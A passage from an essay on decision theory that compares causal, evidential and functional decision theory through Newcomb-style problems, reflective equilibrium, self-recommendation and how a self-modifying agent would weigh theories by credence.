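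Value of paying by Bob's prior = 0.005 × $10,000 − 0.995 × $100 = −$49.50

Alice pays and Bob refuses. If they had updated in the ordinary way, both would have refused.

The critic also doubted that values are as fixed as the comparison suggests. People have only a partial idea of what they value, and work out the rest using their views about evidence and choice. If those views converged, values might partly converge too. This is less likely for an AI whose designers have completely written down its goal.

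### Why reflective equilibrium need not be unique

Reflective equilibrium, in which a reasoner's principles and verdicts support each other, has a similar limitation. In *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023) distinguish whether one person would always reach the same equilibrium from whether different people would. Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath argued in 2010 that people might reach different equilibria because they start from different places. Baumgaertner and Lassiter argue that this can happen even if they start from the same place.

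The method can lead reasoners to different principles because it doesn't tell them what to do when a principle conflicts with an intuition about a case. They can ignore the intuition, put the case aside, change the principle, or decide that the case is too different for the principle to cover. Baumgaertner and Lassiter imagine two reasoners, Tweedledum and Tweedledee, who agree about everything until they meet such a conflict. Tweedledee ignores the intuition and Tweedledum changes the principle. Both have used the method correctly, but they now hold different principles and may respond differently to the next case.

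Baumgaertner and Lassiter built a computer model to find out whether such differences eventually disappear. Each agent starts with a rule and tests it on one case at a time, where a case is a string of answers to yes-or-no questions about its features. The agents work alone, and each is guaranteed to reach an equilibrium, but they tended to reach different ones. Giving them the same intuitions, the same first rule or the same strategy for handling conflicts reduced the differences, but agents could still diverge even with extensive help of this kind. Baumgaertner and Lassiter deliberately made the model favourable to the method, so they expect real people who reflect alone to do no better.

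Freivogel's *Does reflective equilibrium help us converge?* (2023) reports more encouraging simulations. His model does not produce a unique result either, but it increases agreement. He concludes that the method can justify several positions without justifying just any position. The two sets of results are compatible, because reflection can rule out many theories and still leave more than one. Baumgaertner and Lassiter also suggest that real communities reach agreement partly by talking, which their agents could not do. Decision theorists have argued for decades, so their model probably understates how far decision theorists can influence one another.

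Both simulations concern reflective equilibrium in general and do not model CDT or EDT. Beisbart and Brun (2024), in *Is there a defensible conception of reflective equilibrium?*, note that philosophers have discussed using the method in the theory of rationality and have proposed it for philosophy as a whole. In an earlier model they built with Gregor Betz, agents trade off how well a theory accounts for their commitments, how systematic it is, and how close they stay to their original commitments. Someone who cares most about how systematic a theory is might accept that an agent should pay in counterfactual mugging because a simple principle implies it, while someone who cares more about staying close to their original commitments might reject the principle because it implies paying.

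### One conflict and two ways out

Suppose Ruth and Sam start with the same two principles. According to the dominance principle, an agent should choose an act that turns out better than the alternative whatever the world is like. According to the expected value principle, an agent should choose the act with the best expected outcome, given that it chooses that act.

Ruth and Sam already know that the dominance principle needs a restriction. A student might reason that she should take the evening off because she will either pass or fail tomorrow's exam, and either way she would enjoy the evening more if she didn't study. This reasoning is bad because studying makes her more likely to pass. They therefore apply the principle only when the agent's choice makes no difference to which situation the agent is in. They have never had to decide exactly what "makes no difference" means.

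In Newcomb's problem, they must choose between taking both boxes, which pays $1,000 more whatever box B holds, and taking only box B, which has an expected value $979,000 higher.

Ruth interprets "makes no difference" causally. On her reading the dominance principle applies, so she takes both boxes and revises the expected value principle to count only what an act can cause. Sam thinks an act makes no difference only if the probabilities are the same whichever act the agent chooses. On his reading the dominance principle doesn't apply, so he keeps the original expected value principle and takes one box.

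The student's case can't settle which of them is right. Studying causes her to pass and is also evidence that she will, so both interpretations explain her mistake. Harder cases don't force them to agree either. The smoking lesion problem seems to favour Ruth, but Sam can reply with the tickle defence. The twin prisoner's dilemma seems to favour Sam, but Ruth can accept that she would defect against her twin, as Cohen did. Both theories have drawbacks, and Ruth and Sam can each think the other's are worse.

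Ruth might have ended up with Sam's theory if she had met the cases in a different order. If she considered the smoking lesion first and concluded that an agent should ignore what its act is merely evidence for, she would apply that principle to Newcomb's problem and take both boxes. If she considered Newcomb's problem first and found one-boxing obvious, she would apply Sam's principle to the smoking lesion and look for something like the tickle defence to protect it. A participant in *A couple of quick points about “reflective equilibrium”*, a 2013 discussion on LessWrong, suggests that in moral reasoning, too, one person may have several possible equilibria, depending on the order in which they consider the arguments. They may also have none, if they keep changing their mind as they return to old arguments.

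### Theories, intuitions and the order of arguments

The effect of the starting theory is clearest in self-modification, where a CDT agent and an EDT agent install different procedures for dealing with an older twin. Neither agent needs an intuition about the case, and the order in which it heard the arguments would not matter, because it does not use them to choose its procedure.

An agent's starting theory seems to constrain philosophical reflection less than it constrains self-modification, since Spohn was able to give up two-boxing. But he relied on a new sense that blaming the predictor was a poor excuse. A two-boxer who never comes to feel this might read the same arguments and remain a two-boxer.

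Starting intuitions can therefore divide people who begin with the same theory or with none. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* quotes a permissive view of the method, on which intuitions and philosophical theories are all just opinions that a philosopher tries to bring into balance. On that view, people who begin with sufficiently different opinions have little reason to expect the same result. The entry contrasts this with the view that some intuitive moral judgements are foundational, though still open to revision. Such judgements would help agents agree only if the agents shared them.

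People share much of their biology and many of their experiences, so their intuitions probably overlap more than those of arbitrary agents would. An AI system's intuitions depend partly on its training. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL* reports that the language model Kimi became more favourable to CDT after reinforcement learning (training by reward) in dilemmas against copies of itself. This is direct evidence that training can change which theory a model favours, but weaker evidence about which theory it would favour after thinking through the arguments.

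The effect of order is probably the easiest to reduce. An AI could give the same arguments to several copies of itself in different orders and compare their conclusions. If the copies agreed, the order probably made little difference. If they disagreed, the AI would know that its own conclusion depended partly on the order in which it had considered the arguments. The test would not expose a shared bias, since every copy would start with the same intuitions.

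### Why winning does not select a theory

Asking which theory performs better may not settle Ruth and Sam's disagreement. Yudkowsky and Soares encourage this test. According to Schwarz's summary in *On Functional Decision Theory*, they measure whether a pattern of behaviour is rational by how good it is for the agent. But Clifton and DiGiovanni (2024) argue in *Winning isn't enough* that performance cannot select a decision theory by itself, because any precise definition of "winning" either leaves too much open or relies on further assumptions.

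For decision theory in particular, a commenter explained that comparing how well two theories perform requires working out what would happen to an agent if it followed one rather than the other, and that decision theories disagree about how to do that. Suppose the predictor has already filled the boxes. If Ruth holds their contents fixed while she varies the agent's theory, the agent earns $1,000 more with CDT than with FDT. If Sam lets the contents vary with the agent's theory, the agent earns $979,000 more with FDT than with CDT. Ruth and Sam can agree on both calculations and still disagree about which one measures performance.

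Clifton and DiGiovanni consider four more precise meanings of "winning". One is avoiding any strategy when the agent is certain that another would be better for it. Arguments of this kind show that a rational agent must act as if it were maximising expected utility with some prior and some set of preferences, but not which prior it should have, or that it must decide by calculating expected utility. It isn't even clear that an agent must avoid sure losses over time. The philosopher Brian Hedden has argued that a person today and the same person tomorrow are different decision-makers, and that neither has to choose in a way that suits the other. On this view, the CDT agent in Arbital's example could rationally pay for its assistant's threat and later pay to be rid of it.

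"Winning" could also mean doing well in the long run. Some learning methods are guaranteed to approach the best possible performance, in a certain sense, if they can keep trying strategies and observing the results. Clifton and DiGiovanni reply that people cannot observe many of the outcomes they care about most, and that after some mistakes they cannot try again. Long-run performance is also ambiguous in counterfactual mugging. Over thousands of rounds, a policy of paying makes a lot of money overall, but it only loses money in the rounds where the coin lands tails. An agent cannot learn from the results which rounds to count.

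A third possibility is to trust whatever has worked in the past. This is reasonable only if the causes of that success are still present, and a reasoner needs some principle to judge whether they are. One such principle is Occam's razor, the preference for simpler hypotheses. Its past success can't justify it, because the hypothesis that the razor will stop working tomorrow fits the record equally well. The record would also be little help in choosing between CDT and EDT, which give the same advice in most everyday situations.

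Finally, people may say a theory wins when it gives the answer that already seems right to them. Refusing to pay in Evidential Blackmail may feel like winning, and so count in favour of CDT over EDT, but that feeling is one of the starting intuitions on which reasoners differ. In *Anthony DiGiovanni's Shortform*, DiGiovanni asked whether the case for an ontology based on algorithms, such as FDT's, was that it gives intuitive verdicts in certain problems. Someone replied that this sounded right and that the intuitions were very convincing.

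One commenter on *Winning isn't enough* defended the idea of winning by arguing that an accurate predictor makes some outcomes unreal. An agent that takes both boxes will not find the million, so it shouldn't treat that outcome as available. Sam would agree. Ruth would accept that the outcome is very unlikely but would deny that this is a reason to leave $1,000 behind, since her choice does not make the box empty.

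Clifton and DiGiovanni are right that performance can't decide between Ruth and Sam without an assumption that one of them rejects. Performance can still eliminate some theories. A theory that required agents to burn their money for no reason would do badly whether one held the predictor's choice fixed or let it vary. Clifton and DiGiovanni say that to choose among the remaining theories, people need principles that they accept because their "philosophical conscience can't deny them".

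### Whether one theory is correct

A realist about decision theory thinks that one theory is correct whatever anyone believes about it. Realists can accept that Ruth and Sam are both in reflective equilibrium and still think that at least one of them is wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that philosophers have advocated reflective equilibrium as an account of justification, not of truth. Similarly, two detectives can each have good reasons to suspect a different person, even though only one person committed the crime.

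The disagreement may also reflect unfinished inquiry. FDT is recent, and a good account of the logically impossible suppositions it relies on might change many people's minds. In simulations from *A Bayesian Agent-Based Framework for Argument Exchange Across Networks*, agents could fail to agree simply because they had not shared all their information. Such disagreement should shrink as arguments spread.

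The realist's reply would be stronger if it identified the error in a way that both sides recognised. One-boxers may say that two-boxers overlook the link between their own reasoning and the predictor's, while two-boxers may say that one-boxers confuse evidence about the boxes with control over them. Each diagnosis depends on the theory it is meant to support. Realists therefore have to allow that a careful person could be wrong about decision theory and remain unpersuaded by every argument now known. Carol's case shows that this is possible. If the coin has two heads, she is wrong about it and will stay wrong however often she sees it land.

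Even if one theory is correct, agents might never all accept it. They might also converge on a theory when none is correct, if they began with similar enough intuitions and standards. Clifton and DiGiovanni say their argument does not require realism. They concede that in some sense "anything goes", but think people can still reflect on which principles they find most compelling, as they do in ethics.

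An anti-realist might say that the correct theory for Ruth is whichever one she would accept after ideal reflection. But if she would accept CDT after hearing the arguments in one order and EDT after hearing them in another, this definition gives no single answer. She could call one order better than the other, but only by a standard she already accepts. If several copies of Ruth heard the arguments in different orders and ended up disagreeing, a realist would conclude that at least one was wrong and would look for its mistake. An anti-realist could accept that each copy had found a theory that was right for it.

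## Does a theory that advises its own replacement refute itself?

Ruth, who favours CDT, can accept that one-boxers end up richer without doubting her theory. She may be more troubled that CDT would advise her to install a different procedure if she could rewrite herself. This is a result about self-modification, but some philosophers use it as a premise in philosophical revision, because they think a theory that advises its followers to give it up is probably incorrect.

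### The argument in steps

Yudkowsky and Soares use the following argument against CDT:

1. CDT advises an agent that can rewrite itself to replace CDT with another procedure.
2. The correct decision theory would endorse its own use.
3. Therefore, CDT is not the correct decision theory.

The argument is valid, and few people deny that CDT advises its own replacement. The dispute is over the self-endorsement premise, that a correct theory would endorse its own use.

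Yudkowsky and Soares make the premise attractive with a case they take from the philosopher Derek Parfit. An agent is dying in the desert. A driver offers a lift to the city if the agent will pay $1,000 on arrival. The driver cannot enforce the payment, but can detect lies with 99% accuracy. Death would cost the agent the equivalent of $1,000,000. Once in the city, a CDT agent has nothing to gain by paying. It knows this in advance, so it cannot honestly promise to pay, and the driver will probably leave it to die. If the driver makes mistakes equally often in both directions, the expected losses are:

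Agent that will pay = 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,990

Agent that will not pay = 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000

A CDT agent that could rewrite itself before meeting the driver would therefore install a procedure that pays. An EDT agent would too, because it also refuses to pay once it is in the city, so the argument threatens both theories. Yudkowsky and Soares ask why it isn't rational just to pay if it is rational to commit to paying. Commitments require foresight and can use up resources, and an FDT agent pays without committing beforehand.

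They add that anyone would be glad to hear that their beloved daughter followed FDT, because she would get more of what she wanted. They would find it strange if parents had to hide decision theory textbooks from their children to keep them from adopting the correct theory and doing worse.

Part of their case is about the word "rational", which they prefer to reserve for procedures that our best theory of choice endorses. Ruth can use the word differently, so this preference gives her no reason to change her mind. She needs a reason to think a theory is flawed if it doesn't endorse itself.

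### When a theory should recommend itself

Brian Skyrms raised the question in 1982. He pointed out that choosing a decision theory for a whole series of problems is itself a decision problem, so one can apply a decision theory to it, and that theory may recommend itself or a rival. In the passage Meacham quotes in *Binding and Its Consequences* (2010), Skyrms describes both possibilities but does not claim that a correct theory must recommend itself.

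Meacham makes the idea more precise. A strategy specifies an act for every decision problem the agent could face. A theory is self-recommending relative to certain beliefs and preferences if, given them, the strategies its followers would carry out are among those it ranks highest.

Meacham applies this test only to agents who expect to update their beliefs properly, keep their values and follow the theory. Suppose an agent knows that a coin landed heads but will forget this before she can bet on it. Her theory may rank "always bet on heads" above the strategy she will follow, but the fault lies in her memory, not in the theory. She might also expect her values to change, for example from caring about everyone's happiness to caring only about money. Or she might expect to disobey her theory. An alcoholic may rank going to the bar and not drinking above staying at home, yet be right to stay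 at home because she would drink.

CDT and EDT can still fail. EDT fails when both of Newcomb's boxes are transparent, since it ranks a strategy of one-boxing above the two-boxing that its followers carry out. CDT fails in Satan's Apple, a problem that Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne published in 2004. Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces (a half, a quarter, and so on) and offers them to Eve one at a time, speeding up so that he finishes in two minutes. Eating a piece is worth its size to Eve, but if she takes infinitely many, she is expelled from Eden and loses 10 units of value.

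Taking any one piece makes no difference to whether Eve takes infinitely many others, so CDT advises her to take each piece as it comes. She ends up with the whole apple and no garden:

Taking every piece = 1 − 10 = −9

Taking only the first 100 pieces = almost 1

CDT ranks the second strategy far above the one its followers carry out. Nobody in this case predicts anything or rewards a particular way of deciding, so Ruth cannot blame a biased predictor for Eve's loss.

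Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne blame the loss on Eve's inability to bind herself. If she could irrevocably commit to stopping after 100 pieces, CDT would advise her to make that commitment. Under the general version of this defence, which Meacham calls the Binding Principle, a bad result does not count against a theory if it arises only for agents who cannot bind themselves. On this principle, CDT and EDT both pass the test of self-recommendation, because an agent who can bind herself can get the benefits of the better strategy while following either theory.

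Meacham rejects the principle, because an agent who can bind herself has extra options and so faces a different problem. To say that Eve would be all right if she could bind herself is to say that she would be all right in some other situation. The defence would work if no theory could help an agent who lacked this power, but Meacham describes one that can. His "cohesive" decision theory scores each strategy S from the agent's initial standpoint:

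CoEU(S) = Σ ic(w : S) × iu(w)

Here iu(w) is the value the agent initially gave to the possible world w, and ic(w : S) is the initial probability of w supposing that the agent follows S. The agent then performs the act that the best strategy prescribes for its current situation. This is the act it would have bound itself to perform, even if it never had the chance to bind itself.

This theory has problems of its own. It implies that the alcoholic should go to the bar, because going and not drinking is the best strategy, even though she expects to drink. Its evidential version also implies that an agent should leave behind the $1,000 that she can see. Meacham concludes that failing to recommend itself counts against a theory, but that other considerations could outweigh this. That claim is more cautious than the self-endorsement premise, and his examples support it better.

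### "Why ain'cha rich?"

Yudkowsky and Soares say their other arguments have force because FDT's followers do better. The self-endorsement premise therefore depends partly on an older challenge to two-boxers, which Lewis presents as a taunt in *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981): if they are so smart, why aren't they rich? Lewis replies that two-boxers never had a choice about whether to have a million, because there was none to be had when they chose. In his words, "the riches were reserved for the irrational." He takes this from Allan Gibbard and William Harper, who had argued that a good predictor can reward people for being irrational, and that the reward does not make them rational.

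The same reply explains why CDT would advise Ruth to rewrite herself. If someone is about to pay a million dollars to people with an irrational procedure, she has a good reason to acquire one. Carlsmith's example of Paris and Ohio showed that almost any change to oneself can be worth making for enough money, so a profitable change is weak evidence that the old belief or procedure was wrong.

Meacham finds this reply unsatisfying, because it shows only that CDT's defenders are consistent. Someone who follows EDT will say that an act is rational if people predictably get rich by choosing it. Causal decision theorists have therefore looked for cases in which followers of EDT end up poor, such as the one with transparent boxes. Arntzenius offers another case. The Yankees and the Red Sox play ten games, and the Yankees have a 90% chance of winning each. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2,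 and a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Before each bet, an infallible predictor tells the agent whether the bet will win.

A CDT agent ignores the predictor and bets on the Yankees. An EDT agent that hears it will win prefers to win $2, so it bets on the Red Sox. If it hears it will lose, it prefers to lose $1, so again it bets on the Red Sox. Over ten games their expected results are:

CDT agent = 10 × (0.9 × $1 − 0.1 × $2) = $7

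EDT agent = 10 × (0.1 × $2 − 0.9 × $1) = −$7

The challenge therefore cannot show that EDT is better than CDT, although it might count against both. An EDT agent could avoid the loss by committing to bet on the Yankees before it hears the predictions. A CDT agent cannot use advance commitment to escape Newcomb's problem if the predictor makes its forecast before the agent is born.

*Richness and rationality* defends the view, which it attributes to Lewis and Terry Horgan among others, that the challenge does not settle whether CDT is adequate. In *Riches and Rationality*, Gallow looks for a connection between money and rationality that a two-boxer could accept. In his dialogue, the one-boxer Erica questions the two-boxer Chloe, who concludes that the sign of rationality is the wealth people create in the long run, not the wealth they end up with. This seems to favour Chloe in an ordinary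 Newcomb's problem, because she adds $1,000 to whatever the predictor gave her, while Erica adds nothing to a much larger gift. Erica can object that this way of measuring created wealth holds the contents of the box fixed, and that whether to hold them fixed is what she and Chloe disagree about.

Schwarz, in *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, describes a demon who pays the other side. In Newcomb's Revenge, the transparent box again holds $1,000, and the agent may take the opaque box or both. The demon puts a million in the opaque box if it thinks the agent would take two boxes in the original problem. Everyone should now take both boxes, including followers of FDT. If neither predictor makes a mistake, they get:

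| Agent's disposition in Newcomb's problem | Result in Newcomb's problem | Result in Newcomb's Revenge |
|---|---|---|
| Takes one box | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |
| Takes both boxes | $1,000 | $1,001,000 |

Yudkowsky and Soares would call the second problem unfair because it punishes the agent for what it would do in a different problem. Schwarz sees no reason to consider it less fair than the first. The problems do differ, because in Newcomb's problem the predictor responds to the choice the agent is making. But this difference affects what the agent should do only if an agent should treat a past prediction as depending on its present choice, which causal decision theorists deny.

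### Accepting the inconsistency

Ruth could accept that rational agents make plans they will later have reason to abandon. Burgess (2004), in *The Newcomb problem*, divides the problem into two stages. The agent should commit to one box before the predictor has gathered its information, and take both boxes afterwards. He says one-boxing looks better at the later stage only if the agent relies on evidence it would have if it took one box, and not just on the evidence it has while deliberating.

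Yudkowsky and Soares report that when they spoke in 2015, James Joyce, who wrote a standard book on CDT, also accepted the inconsistency over time. They disagree with him and Burgess because they think the theory that describes a rational procedure should also recommend using it.

Advice can change over time without being wrong. For example, insurance is worth buying before a fire but not after it. But a CDT agent may pay to prevent its later self from acting rationally, which people who buy insurance don't do. Burgess's account explains why the agent's interests change between the two stages. It does not remove the feeling that something has gone wrong when an agent has to restrain its own good judgement, though people who lack that feeling will find the explanation complete.

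### Schelling's answer to armed robbery

Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, describes a case where it seems clearly rational to make oneself irrational. A robber breaks into a man's house and orders him to open a safe full of gold. The police are fifteen minutes away, and the robber threatens to start shooting the man's children unless he gets the gold within five. Giving him the gold would be dangerous, because he might kill the whole family before leaving to stop them from describing his car to the police. Ignoring the threat would also be dangerous, because the robber might kill one child to show that he is serious.

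The man remembers reading Thomas Schelling, an economist who studied how people can gain by limiting their own choices. He drinks a drug that makes him very irrational for a short time. He staggers around the room, says he loves his children, and asks the robber to kill them. When the robber tortures him, he says it is agony and asks the robber to continue. Threats no longer work on him, so the robber can't make him open the safe. The robber also has less reason to kill him, because he seems incapable of noting down a number plate. The robber's best option is to run.

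Parfit thinks that, on any plausible theory of rationality, it was rational for the man to take the drug. What he does under its influence may still be irrational. There is a small risk that he will hurt his children himself before the police arrive, and if he did, nobody would defend this by saying that taking the drug was a good idea.

The philosopher David Gauthier held a contrary view. He assumed that a rational person maximises their own expected utility, and argued that if having a certain disposition is best for someone, it is rational to act on it, even when the act itself makes things worse for them. Honest people attract partners whom cheats cannot find, so being honest is to their advantage. On his view, an honest person therefore acts rationally in keeping a promise even when breaking it would be better for them. As Parfit (2001) explains in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*,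 Gauthier conceded that moral acts may be worse for us, and that we may know this.

Parfit objects that a generally useful disposition can still require a disastrous act. Suppose a shopkeeper makes herself ignore all threats because this discourages robbers. A man who knows nothing about her then threatens to blow them both up unless she gives him a sandwich. If Gauthier is right, it is rational for her to refuse and die. Parfit thinks that a rational person would not knowingly defeat her own aims in this way. He also argues that even if believing Gauthier's account of rationality were useful, that would not make it true.

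Gauthier later narrowed his view, holding that an agent should carry on with a plan only as long as it expects to do better than if it had never adopted the plan. This lets the shopkeeper hand over the sandwich, because her policy has left her worse off than having no policy. The hitchhiker should still pay the driver, because without the plan to pay they would have died in the desert. The revised view handles Parfit's objection much better, but Ruth can still ask why the hitchhiker, now safely in the city, should care how they got there.

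Parfit's case shows that a procedure can be worth installing and still be irrational to act on, but not that one-boxing is irrational. One-boxers and two-boxers agree that a man who asks a robber to shoot his children is acting irrationally, but they disagree about which choice in Newcomb's problem is rational.

The case is also a problem for the self-endorsement premise. If every plausible theory would advise the man to take the drug, every plausible theory sometimes advises its own replacement, and a premise that covered all cases would refute them all. Yudkowsky and Soares can avoid this by limiting the premise to fair problems, in which the outcome depends only on what the agent does or would do in the problem at hand. The robbery is not fair if the robber responds to signs of madness rather than to the man's choices.

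That makes the definition of fairness very important, and Yudkowsky and Soares admit they don't have a precise one. To show the difficulty, they imagine someone who punishes anyone who acts the same way as a copy of a particular FDT agent. The punishment depends only on what people do, but that FDT agent always loses. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz adds that defenders of CDT will say Newcomb's problem is unfair too, because the outcome depends on what is in the opaque box, which the agent cannot control.

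### Plans and single choices

The man in Parfit's case uses a drug to change how he thinks. In *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory*, Schwarz considers whether an agent whose goals stay the same and who learns nothing surprising could still choose a series of acts that it would have rejected as a plan. He discusses Arif Ahmed's example, Newcomb Insurance.

The agent first chooses between one box and two. The transparent box is empty, and the opaque box holds $100 if the predictor expected the agent to take that box alone. Before opening it, the agent must bet on whether the prediction was right. A bet that it was right wins $25 or loses $75, and a bet that it was wrong wins $75 or loses $25. The four possible plans pay as follows:

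| | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Takes one box, bets prediction was right | $125 | −$75 |
| Takes one box, bets prediction was wrong | $75 | $75 |
| Takes both boxes, bets prediction was right | $25 | $25 |
| Takes both boxes, bets prediction was wrong | $175 | −$25 |

The agent is almost certain that the predictor is right, so it will later bet on the predictor, and it can foresee this when it chooses between the boxes. If it also expects that the predictor foresaw one-boxing, it takes one box and gets $125. But taking both boxes and betting against the predictor would have paid $50 more, whatever the prediction was. CDT has led the agent to a series of acts that it knew was worse than another.

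Ahmed uses this against the usual defence of two-boxing, which is that nobody should choose an act they know to be worse than another available act. He argues that if this principle is right, it should also hold for a series of acts. Schwarz replies that an agent controls only its present act. When it chooses boxes it cannot also place the bet, and when it bets it can no longer change which boxes it took. Its later choices are like another person's. Two people who both defect in a prisoner's dilemma would have done better if both had cooperated, but neither could bring that about alone.

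His reply also applies to self-modification. When Ruth considers installing a one-boxing procedure, she can control both what the predictor will find and what she will later do, but once she is standing in front of the boxes, she can control only which ones she takes. CDT gives different advice in the two cases because her options differ, so it does not contradict itself.

Being able to choose a whole plan can even be harmful. Schwarz, in *More on dynamic consistency in CDT*, lets the agent in Newcomb Insurance toss a coin to decide how many boxes to take. The predictor can foresee that the agent will toss the coin, but not how it will land. A CDT agent choosing a whole plan can then rationally settle only on tossing the coin and betting against the predictor, which yields $75 on average. An agent that makes the two choices separately can take one box, bet on the predictor and get $125. This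 result depends on Schwarz's preferred version of CDT, in which an agent may choose only the best of the options that still look best once it expects to choose them. If that version is right, an agent cannot assume that doing what it would have bound itself to do always makes it richer.

Dmitri Gallow offered Schwarz a harder case in the comments. An agent chooses one of three boxes arranged in a circle, and may then pay $60 to exchange it for the next box. A reliable predictor has left empty the box that the agent will end up with, put $100 in the box after it, and put a bill for $100 in the box before it. Let x be the probability that the agent keeps its first box. CDT then gives these values:

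Keeping the box = x × $0 − (1 − x) × $100 = $100x − $100

Exchanging it = x × $100 + (1 − x) × $0 − $60 = $100x − $60

Exchanging is better by $40 whatever x is, so the agent pays $60 and receives an empty box, although it would have lost nothing by keeping the first one. Schwarz answered that if the predictor cannot foresee how the agent will settle its indecision at the first stage, the agent should not exchange. But he agreed that it must exchange if the predictor can foresee this, and he called the case worrying.

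Ruth could still answer as Lewis did. An agent that keeps its box had the chance to gain $40 by exchanging, while an agent that exchanges had a choice between losing $60 and losing $100. Even so, a theory's account of what an agent controls has a drawback if the theory's followers can foresee a certain loss and know that people who act differently will avoid it.

### Whether the theories answer different questions

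Paul Christiano has suggested that much of the disagreement about updateless choice is about what decision theory is for. Someone designing an AI system wants to know which procedure to build into it, while someone else may want to know which act is right for an agent already in a given situation. Christiano thinks that causal decision theorists would not recommend building an AI that uses CDT, because doing so would have bad consequences. They could also agree that they should stop doing what they consider right, if they could become a different kind of person. On this view, Ruth can recommend building an agent that pays the driver and still say that paying is the wrong choice once the agent is in the city.

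In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz makes a similar distinction. He imagines someone who could avoid ruin by paying a blackmailer $1, once, with no effect on anyone's later behaviour. He thinks it would be insane not to pay, even though people who refuse to pay receive fewer threats. Schwarz regards designing an agent that does well over its whole life as a separate problem, in which the number of threats it receives does matter. He admits that neither he nor Yudkowsky and Soares can prove their verdict from neutral premises.

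He also doubts that the engineer should build an FDT agent, because the engineer could instead keep CDT and change what the agent wants. In his version of the twin prisoner's dilemma, Twinky and her clone each serve one year if both stay silent and five if both confess. If only one confesses, she goes free and the other serves ten. Suppose Twinky comes to care about her clone's sentence as much as her own. If the clone stays silent, they serve two years in total if Twinky stays silent and ten if she confesses. If the clone confesses, the total is ten either way. Twinky now has a reason to stay silent under CDT. Likewise, a CDT agent proud enough to prefer ruin to submitting to blackmail would refuse to pay.

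A selfish CDT agent might therefore do best, by selfish standards, to give itself less selfish preferences. Nobody would conclude that the agent had been mistaken about what it wanted. Ruth can ask why advice to change a decision theory should refute the theory if advice to change a preference does not refute the preference. A defender of the self-endorsement premise could reply that a decision theory, unlike a preference, is meant to be an authority on how to choose. That is true, but a good authority may advise an agent to install another procedure.

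The different-questions diagnosis explains the hitchhiker case well, because the driver judges the agent after it has adopted its procedure. It does not explain disagreements in cases where the prediction has already been made. Suppose a predictor has already forecast which procedure a designer will build and filled the boxes accordingly. A designer who follows CDT will build a two-boxer, and one who follows FDT will build a one-boxer. They disagree about what to build for the same reason that they disagree about what to choose. Christiano allows for this, since he treats the dispute between causal and evidential reasoning as separate from the one about updateless choice.

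### What depends on the premise

If Ruth accepts the self-endorsement premise for fair problems and counts Newcomb's problem as fair, she has to give up CDT. She has no reason to adopt ordinary EDT instead, since it also advises its followers to replace it when the boxes are transparent. FDT is a better candidate. Yudkowsky and Soares say that, as far as they know, an FDT agent would never want to replace its theory in a fair problem.

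The premise also allows theories other than FDT. CDT's successor would keep itself too, even though it still defects against an older twin. So a theory can endorse its own use and still treat old predictions exactly as CDT does. To rule out the successor, Ruth needs a further argument, such as that the date of its installation is arbitrary.

Meacham's cohesive theory leaves a similar gap because it has a causal and an evidential version. Suppose Ruth adopts the causal version and Sam, who began with EDT, adopts the evidential one. Both now pay the driver, and both take one box from a predictor that examines them during their lives. But if the predictor made its forecast before they were born, Ruth takes both boxes, because no strategy of hers could have affected the forecast, while Sam takes one. They agree about many more cases since accepting that a theory should recommend itself, but they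 still disagree about what an agent should hold fixed.

If Ruth rejects the premise, she can keep CDT without contradicting herself. Parfit calls a theory indirectly self-defeating if people who try to achieve the aims it gives them achieve those aims less well than they would with a different disposition. He does not consider this a failure on the theory's own terms, because the theory can advise people to acquire the better disposition. Ruth would install CDT's successor and still believe that CDT is correct. If a later predictor had filled the box, she would leave the $1,000 behind while believing that this was a mistake.

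## Can an agent be argued out of the theory it runs?

Ruth could go on believing CDT after she had stopped running it. Conversely, an agent may accept an argument that CDT is wrong and still choose exactly as CDT prescribes.

An agent doesn't choose what it finds convincing. Spohn, for example, could not have chosen to see two-boxing as a mistake in exchange for money. But an agent that can rewrite itself does choose whether to install a new decision procedure, and it makes that choice with the procedure it already runs. An argument for FDT can therefore completely convince a CDT agent without changing how it makes decisions, because the agent uses CDT to work out whether acting on the argument would lead to better outcomes.

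### Judgement and code

How much this matters depends on the agent's design. One kind of agent works out which option is right and then takes that option. If an argument persuades it of FDT, its next choice will follow FDT without any self-modification.

Another kind of agent has two parts. The first forms beliefs about everything, including philosophy. The second is fixed code that applies CDT's formula to those beliefs. Suppose this agent reads about the two calculators and becomes 90% confident that FDT is correct. The second part treats this as one more fact about the world. It doesn't change what the agent's acts can cause, so every expected value stays the same. If a predictor scanned the agent on Monday, the agent still calculates on Tuesday that installing one-boxing would lose it $1,000, so it declines, even though it believes it is probably making a mistake.

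The belief would affect this agent's choices if the agent also wanted to choose correctly for its own sake. Suppose it values doing what the correct theory recommends at V dollars. With 90% confidence in FDT, it gains 0.9V − 0.1V, or 0.8V, by installing one-boxing, and it loses $1,000. It therefore installs one-boxing if V is more than $1,250. Designers could build in such a desire, but it would have to outweigh any loss calculated under CDT.

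People probably fall between the two designs. Someone can accept that money already spent should not affect a decision and still sit through a bad film because they paid for the ticket.

### Weighing theories by confidence

An agent that is unsure which theory is correct might give each of them some influence. In *Normative Uncertainty*, the philosopher William MacAskill (2014) proposes that it should work out the value of an act under each theory, multiply each value by its credence in that theory (its degree of confidence, from 0 to 1), and add up the results:

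MEV(a) = Σ credence(D) × V_D(a)

Here V_D(a) is the value of act a according to decision theory D, and MEV(a) is what MacAskill calls its meta expected value.

Retro Blackmail, in which the agent must pay $100 million or suffer $150 million in damage, shows what difference this makes. By CDT's calculation, the patch loses the agent $50 million if it is certain that the instance in the researcher's prediction will reject the patch. By FDT's calculation, the patch prevents the blackmail and gains $100 million. If c is the agent's credence in FDT and the rest of its credence is in CDT, then:

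Value of the patch = c × $100 million − (1 − c) × $50 million

The patch is worth installing if c is more than one third:

| Credence in FDT | Value of installing the patch |
|---|---|
| 10% | −$35 million |
| One third | $0 |
| 40% | $10 million |
| 90% | $85 million |

An agent can therefore install the patch while thinking that CDT is probably right. If Alice's credence in FDT is 40% and Bob's is 90%, they disagree about which theory is more likely to be correct, but both install it. Weighting can lead agents to act the same way before argument has resolved their disagreement.

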